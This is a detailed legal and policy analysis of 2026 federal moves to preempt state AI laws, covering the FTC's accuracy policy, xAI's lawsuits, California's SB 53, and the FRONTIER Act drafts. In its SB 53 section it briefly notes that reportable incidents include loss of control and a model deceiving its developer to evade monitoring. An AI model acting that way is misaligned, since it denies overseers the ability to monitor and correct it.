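Commerce has not issued the condition, so it has not yet had to defend it. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that Commerce's broadband agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), postponed the guidance on March 6. Officials then promised guidance on the leftover money within two months, and later "this summer." In September, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the agency would instead use some of the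 $21 billion to connect more homes and businesses. Later that month, a bipartisan group of senators asked for the missing guidance. Roll Call reported that the notice on AI laws had not appeared either.

The order also tells every agency to consider adding a similar condition to its discretionary grants. A state that already has an offending law could keep the grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while it receives the money.

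These threats may have had some effect before anyone carried them out. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 29 states that had enacted AI legislation by midyear and suggests that federal pressure may have kept the number down. The evidence is weak, since Texas and three other states hold no regular session in even-numbered years. White House staff also applied more direct pressure by calling legislators in Republican states to ask for changes to AI bills, according to Axios.

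### The FTC's deception theory

Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs." The commission voted 2–0 to release a draft on July 1, 2026, almost four months late.

The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) starts from what customers expect. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), it argues that AI companies tell the public, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. It concludes that a company deceives its customers if it secretly steers its model toward another goal, such as an ideological one. Ordinary factual errors caused by technical limits do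 not count as deception. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* adds that blocking illegal content does not count either.

Under this theory, the commission says, a company that distorts its model's answers without telling users cannot use a state requirement as an excuse. A state law that requires such deception is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme," according to the FTC announcement. In its main example, Colorado, the commission objects that even the state's revised law may hold a developer liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way, which could push the developer to alter the model's answers as a precaution.

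EPIC argues that only Congress can preempt state AI laws and that the FTC is trying to get around Congress's refusal to do so. It also argues that obeying a state consumer-protection law cannot be deceptive. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), joined by the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, adds that customers expect the products they buy to comply with the law. Someone who buys a hiring tool does not expect it to reject older applicants, so a developer that corrects this fault has not betrayed the buyer's trust.

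EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot preempt state law, but the FTC claims that Section 5 itself, which Congress did pass, conflicts with some state laws. A court could agree with that reading without giving the statement any legal force, though it would probably give the commission's opinion little weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the FDA's assertion, in the introduction to a labeling rule, that federal law preempted many injury suits.

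A worse problem for the theory is that a company can usually obey both laws by telling its users the truth. The FTC accepts that a clear and prominent disclosure avoids deception, so a developer that adjusts its model to comply with Colorado law could disclose the adjustment. Impossibility preemption would then fail unless the state prohibited the disclosure. Arnold & Porter suggests that the commission could instead claim obstacle preemption, arguing that state laws encourage distortions too complicated to disclose fully. But Congress wrote Section 5 to stop businesses from misleading people, and a state law against discrimination does not frustrate that purpose merely because some companies might respond to it badly.

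The statement could still frighten companies, because the FTC can investigate and sue them under Section 5 without first establishing preemption. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) contend that using Section 5 this way would violate the First Amendment. The public comment period closed on July 31, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would only describe how the commission intends to apply the law. A formal FTC rule against a specific deceptive practice could preempt conflicting state law, but to issue one, the commission would have to complete a long procedure and show that the practice is widespread.

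### Colorado changes its law

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, brought the first court challenge to Colorado's 2024 AI Act. On April 9, 2026, it sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in *xAI v. Weiser*, asking a federal court to block the law before it took effect at the end of June. The company argued, among other things, that the law violated the First Amendment by pressing it to change the output of its chatbot, Grok.

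The Justice Department joined the suit later that month. Its complaint relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which restricts government discrimination by race and sex, rather than on preemption. Colorado's law required companies to prevent discrimination, including unintentional disadvantages for protected groups, but exempted systems used to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that the state was pushing companies to treat people differently by race and sex while permitting the kinds of discrimination it favored.

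This choice of argument makes sense given the doubts about when the Justice Department may sue. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join an equal-protection case about race or sex that someone else has started, but no similar law lets the Attorney General join cases about free speech or interstate commerce.

The challenge to the diversity exemption was the stronger half of the case because the Supreme Court has become very skeptical of racial preferences, most clearly in its 2023 ruling against affirmative action in college admissions. If a court accepted the challenge to the duty to prevent unintentional disparities, it would also cast doubt on a federal civil rights statute that has imposed a similar duty on employers for more than 50 years. Neither argument would work against a law like SB 53, which does not classify anyone by race or sex.

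On May 14, before any court had ruled on these claims, Colorado repealed the 2024 law and enacted a replacement without the provisions that xAI and the department had challenged. Federal courts ordinarily do not rule on a law that a state has already replaced, so any further challenge has to show what is wrong with the new law. The administration can fairly count the repeal as a success, though the lawsuit was only one of the pressures on the state. Colorado's governor had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it once.

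### Regulating beyond the state's borders

Companies can challenge state AI laws without help from any federal agency. One of their arguments, which the task force also has instructions to use, relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. This is a limit on the states that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce, and it applies even when Congress has done nothing.

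The argument became much harder to win after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork but import nearly all of it, so the law mostly affected farms in other states. The producers argued that a state may not control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have such effects. The Court explained that the main purpose of the dormant Commerce Clause is to stop states from favoring their own businesses over out-of-state competitors.

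Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may still strike down a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to apply this test, but six of them wanted to keep it.

An AI company's *Pike* challenge would be strongest against a law that dictates how a model must behave. Training a separate model for each state would be very expensive, so the strictest state could end up setting the rules for the whole country. The pork producers made a similar argument about their supply chains and lost, but their case would have been stronger if two states had required incompatible pens. An AI developer might eventually face that kind of conflict if one state required an answer that another prohibited.

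A duty to publish a safety plan is much easier to defend. The developer can satisfy several states by posting one document online and adding any details that particular states require. California also has no obvious protectionist motive, since many of the companies that SB 53 regulates have their headquarters there. A company might have a better case if it had no operations or customers in California and used its model only internally, because the Court in *Ross* left some room to challenge laws that directly regulate business with no connection to the state.

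### Forced disclosure and free speech

The First Amendment is a more serious threat to laws that require companies to publish information, because it can protect a company from having to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), however, the Supreme Court allowed a state to require lawyers' advertisements to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the services offered, as long as the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are far stricter when a state makes a company express opinions on disputed subjects.

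xAI tested this distinction in *xAI v. Bonta*, a suit against California's AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used to train their systems. The company argued that the law forced it to speak and made it give away trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, having found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling is a good sign for disclosure laws, but only a preliminary one. It also concerned training data, a subject on which a developer can report facts without giving an opinion.

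Safety plans contain both facts and opinions. Statements about which tests a developer runs, or who can stop a release, describe the company's own practices and fit *Zauderer* fairly well. Saying whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon involves judgment, and developers disagree about how to assess this.

Two 2024 rulings from the federal appeals court that covers California show the danger. One blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other blocked a requirement that online services assess whether they might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce that risk. A developer could argue that a catastrophic-risk assessment likewise forces it to take sides on a controversial question.

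California would have a good argument that those two laws were different. Both concerned what people may read and say online, and the court feared that the state was using reports to influence lawful speech. A safety plan mostly describes a product's dangers and its maker's precautions, so a law that lets the developer describe its own methods is likely to survive. The state would have a weaker case if it told developers which risks to call serious or made them endorse its conclusions.

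Companies can also use the same argument against the administration. Arnold & Porter notes that they may object to the FTC's proposal as forced speech if the commission requires them to describe their models' aims in its preferred terms.

### Section 230 and text a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, expressly displaces some state claims against online companies. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and it bars liability under any state law that is inconsistent with this rule. If a user posts a false accusation on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network.

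The protection does not cover content that the service creates. The statute counts a company as a content provider if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, the developer's protection depends on whether the words came from someone else.

Developers can argue that others supplied the content of a chatbot's answers. A model learns from text that other people wrote, and it answers only when a user asks. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other people's websites, and a chatbot that summarizes a web page does something similar. The developer also doesn't choose each sentence the chatbot produces, just as a search company doesn't choose each extract.

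The argument against Section 230 protection is better. A model usually produces new sentences rather than passing on a document somebody gave it, and these sentences can contain claims that appear nowhere in its training data or the user's question. The developer built and trained the system, so it is at least partly responsible for creating them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* that Section 230 would not protect such text, though the Court decided the case without interpreting the statute.

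Lower courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects even services that only recommend other people's posts. In 2024, one federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and let a mother sue over a video challenge that had killed her daughter. Another reached the opposite result in 2025, in a case about extremist material on Facebook. Section 230 is less likely to cover answers that a chatbot writes itself than to cover either company's recommendations.

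AI developers seem to have recognized that Section 230 is a weak defense. OpenAI won a defamation suit in Georgia in 2025 without relying on it. Character.AI did not rely on it either when it asked a Florida court that year to dismiss a suit over a teenager's suicide, and the judge let most of the claims proceed.

Image tools are a harder case, because users often supply part of the material. In July 2026, xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude pictures of real people, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). The user provides the original photograph, but the software creates the nude image. Under the ordinary meaning of "in whole or in part," the software's developer would have trouble claiming that the result came entirely from someone else.

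Section 230 is even less useful against a duty to publish a safety plan, because that duty would regulate what the developer discloses about its own conduct without treating the developer as the publisher of another person's words.

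## What a federal AI statute would replace and what it would leave

Congress can write binding rules for AI companies and decide which state rules they override, which an executive order cannot do. The main 2026 proposals focus on state laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Most of those laws follow California's SB 53.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

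A large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must explain how the developer tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon. Every frontier developer must also publish a report with each new model.

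No California official decides whether a plan is good enough. Bullock points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that a bare-bones document describing its precautions in general terms is enough for xAI to comply.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring if that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

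The law protects employees who work on these risks and report a violation or a specific, substantial danger to the public. Large developers must give them an internal channel for anonymous reports. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks the publishing and reporting rules.

SB 53 also lets developers follow federal incident-reporting standards instead of California's if the state's Office of Emergency Services designates them. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that chooses this option is treated as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal standard. The option does not extend to safety plans. Another clause preempts recent city and county rules on the same subject, giving California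 the kind of uniformity within the state that AI companies want Congress to create nationally.

### The other state laws

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it lets the state's financial regulator write more detailed rules. Illinois's SB 315 has the same deadline and adds independent audits.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act covers automated tools that help make decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Developers must document these tools for their customers, and the customers must tell people when a tool contributed to a decision against them. Texas's TRAIGA prohibits developing AI for certain harmful purposes, including producing child sexual abuse material. Utah's 2024 law requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and lets companies test products under temporarily relaxed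 state rules.

### Is there a patchwork?

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a developer that trains one model and sells it everywhere should not have to comply with 50 sets of state laws. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the effort in the House, says a uniform standard would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" and give developers clear rules. Another argument for a national rule is that people in Ohio cannot vote out the California legislators whose rules shape the products they use.

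Smaller companies have a more practical complaint. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and Obernolte's partner on AI legislation, cites AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, as an example. The law has no size threshold, so a startup has to comply just as OpenAI does.

The frontier laws conflict very little. Bullock describes the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the main differences as reporting deadlines, penalty sizes, the Illinois audits, and the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require. A developer can comply with all three states' laws by reporting within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and filing the extra forms. The extra cost is small for a company that spends billions of dollars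 on training. The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on hiring tools and training data, which apply to much smaller businesses.

Defenders of state laws often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state may "serve as a laboratory" for the rest of the country. The frontier laws fit that description. Illinois took parts of the California and New York laws and added audits, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune (2026), and members of Congress then borrowed from the states, in places almost word for word. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set strong protections and let states go further as new harms appear.

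Bullock, who otherwise defends state laws, doubts that a state can run a good audit program. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but lets AI companies choose and pay them, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. The Commerce Department could license auditors and write detailed standards. That is a good reason to pass a federal law but a weaker reason to preempt the Illinois law, since the two could operate together.

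Past practice supports both camps. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress preempts state law, it usually supplies a federal replacement. But it has sometimes left room for a state that acted first. When Congress took over emission standards for new cars in 1967, it let California apply for permission to keep stricter ones, and it later allowed other states to copy them. Congress has also never replaced the patchwork of state data breach laws with a single national rule. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about breaches, and by 2018 every state had one.

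### Floors, ceilings and expiry dates

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The privacy rules under HIPAA, the 1996 health insurance law, for example, displace contrary state laws except those that protect patients' privacy more strictly. A hospital generally has 30 days under the federal rules to give patients copies of their records, but California allows only 15, so hospitals there must meet the shorter deadline.

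A federal ceiling prevents states from setting stricter rules than Congress does. In 2003, California passed a law against sending marketing email without the recipient's consent. Before that law took effect, Congress displaced the consent requirement with the CAN-SPAM Act, which allows companies to send such email until the recipient objects. States may still prohibit false or deceptive messages, and a savings clause preserves state laws that are not specific to email, such as trespass and contract law.

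Congress can also add a sunset, a date on which preemption expires unless Congress renews it. Trahan's office argues that a sunset forces Congress to return to the subject. But renewal can become routine. Congress banned state taxes on internet access for three years in 1998, extended the ban several times, and made it permanent in 2016.

### The words that trigger preemption

The phrase connecting a state law to the federal subject can matter as much as the subject itself. Courts have read "relating to" very broadly, to cover any state law that refers to the subject or has a connection with it. CAN-SPAM uses "expressly regulates", which Bullock reads as a test of the state law's wording, under which a law that never mentions commercial email is not preempted.

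The 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which Bullock could not find in any existing preemption statute. Bullock expects courts to place it between the other two phrases and to consider what a state law does in practice, regardless of how legislators described it.

The main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had forbidden slaughterhouses to process pigs that could not walk, or to sell their meat. Federal law barred states from adding to the federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that its ban on selling the meat regulated only sales. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." Otherwise, a state could impose any slaughterhouse rule it liked by banning the sale of meat produced in another way.

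A state could try something similar with AI by forbidding companies to offer children a chatbot unless its model reliably refuses sexual conversations. The law would regulate the offer of a product, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. *Harris* suggests that a court would look at that effect, but it does not settle the matter because the meat statute's preemption clause was broader than "specifically regulating."

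### From the White House framework to the June draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations that Trump had ordered in December. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, penalizing developers for other people's misuse of their models, or burdening the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it. States would keep generally applicable laws, including fraud and child-protection laws, and would still control where data centers are built and how their own agencies use AI. The White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. The bargain was one-sided because Congress would have displaced California's SB 53 without placing comparable duties on frontier developers. Congress has not enacted the recommendations.

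In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock says the announcement made administration officials take AI's security risks more seriously. It also helped bring Trahan into negotiations with Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democratic partner on preemption.

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June, would have turned much of SB 53 into federal law and required large frontier developers to hire federally licensed auditors. It also proposed $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up from $15 million. In return, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The draft defined development as work done before release, including training, fine-tuning and deciding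 whether a model is safe enough to deploy. States could still have regulated what happened after release, and generally applicable laws would have remained in force.

The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how much state law the draft would displace. Trahan's office named the three frontier laws, AB 2013, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video, and said product liability claims would survive. Bullock's list is longer and includes TRAIGA, Colorado's new law and some of California's privacy rules. Bullock would have accepted a straight exchange of state frontier laws for federal ones, but judged the draft worse than no bill because it would also block laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029. The sponsors' own list supports this criticism, because AB 2013 covers companies of every size and the draft offered no replacement for most of those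 companies.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead Public First, objected that the draft made federal rules a ceiling when they should be a floor, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The three-year limit also helped the states less than it seems. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time. If Congress then failed to act, neither set of federal rules would remain, and states would have to resume enforcing their laws after a long break.

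### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

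The bill would place more requirements on larger developers. All frontier developers would publish reports on new models. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. Licensed verifiers would continually assess the largest companies. The Commerce Secretary could temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

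Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. Its savings clause protects generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' control over their own use of AI. AB 2013 would probably survive because it requires summaries of training data whether or not the data relates to catastrophic risk.

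The word "new" is badly chosen because it could mean either obligations beyond those in the federal act or obligations that states adopt after the act passes. The second meaning would leave SB 53 in force. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" the laws it covers. A court would therefore probably choose the first meaning, but Congress could remove the doubt with a few words.

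Some of SB 53 might still remain. The disclosures covered by the federal bill are those made by developers, so California could probably keep protecting employees who report dangers. The bill also leaves a surprising opening for stricter laws. A state could not require developers to obtain a safety certificate, but a direct ban on releasing models without a particular safeguard does not fit easily into any of the three areas. Developers would have to challenge such a law through implied preemption, by arguing that it obstructed the federal plan.

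Critics on the other side object that the preemption section has no expiry date and covers developers of every size, including those too small for the federal duties. Commerce could raise the size and computing thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models, states could not impose disclosure rules, and Congress would have to amend the law. Some former critics were nonetheless satisfied. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" while asking for further improvements.

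### Later proposals

Senate negotiators were working on their own bill by September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would not have required evaluators to have a license, and the government would have had to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

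Trahan moved toward the states' position after the midterm elections. On November 19 she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would let states go beyond the federal requirements. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised the full text later. The wording will matter because a floor needs a test for deciding which state laws are stricter. A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but two different kinds of audit are harder to compare. Companies that want one national rule can object that a floor would raise standards in states without AI laws and leave the patchwork of state laws in place elsewhere.

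### Four examples

The table compares the House version of the 2025 moratorium with the later proposals. The chatbot law in the third row requires companies to prevent sexual conversations with children. The negligence suit is by someone injured by a chatbot's careless medical advice.

| State law or claim | 2025 moratorium | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Blocked | Mostly displaced for three years | Mostly displaced; whistleblower rules probably kept | Kept where it is stricter; otherwise uncertain |
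| Colorado's new law | Blocked | Uncertain | Probably kept | Kept |
| Child-safety law for chatbots | Blocked, unless its penalties are criminal | Uncertain | Kept | Kept |
| Negligence suit | Probably kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

It is uncertain whether the June draft would preempt Colorado's law, because the law regulates both AI developers and those who use their products, such as employers. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt it. That seems right for the developers' duties, at least where they concern work done before release. But an employer's notice to a rejected applicant concerns the use of a finished product, which the draft leaves to the states. Whether the draft would preempt the chatbot law depends on whether companies could comply by filtering conversations after release or would have to retrain the model.

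Even the negligence suit could be preempted. If the Commerce Department deliberately let companies choose between safeguards, a developer could cite *Geier*, the airbag case, against a suit that would take away that choice.

### Prospects in Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

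Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Trahan argued in a December 1 article, which Targeted News Service summarized, that voters had backed AI guardrails and that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to deliver them. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, points out that any bill must survive a veto by a president who favors light regulation. An override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a federal floor will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.
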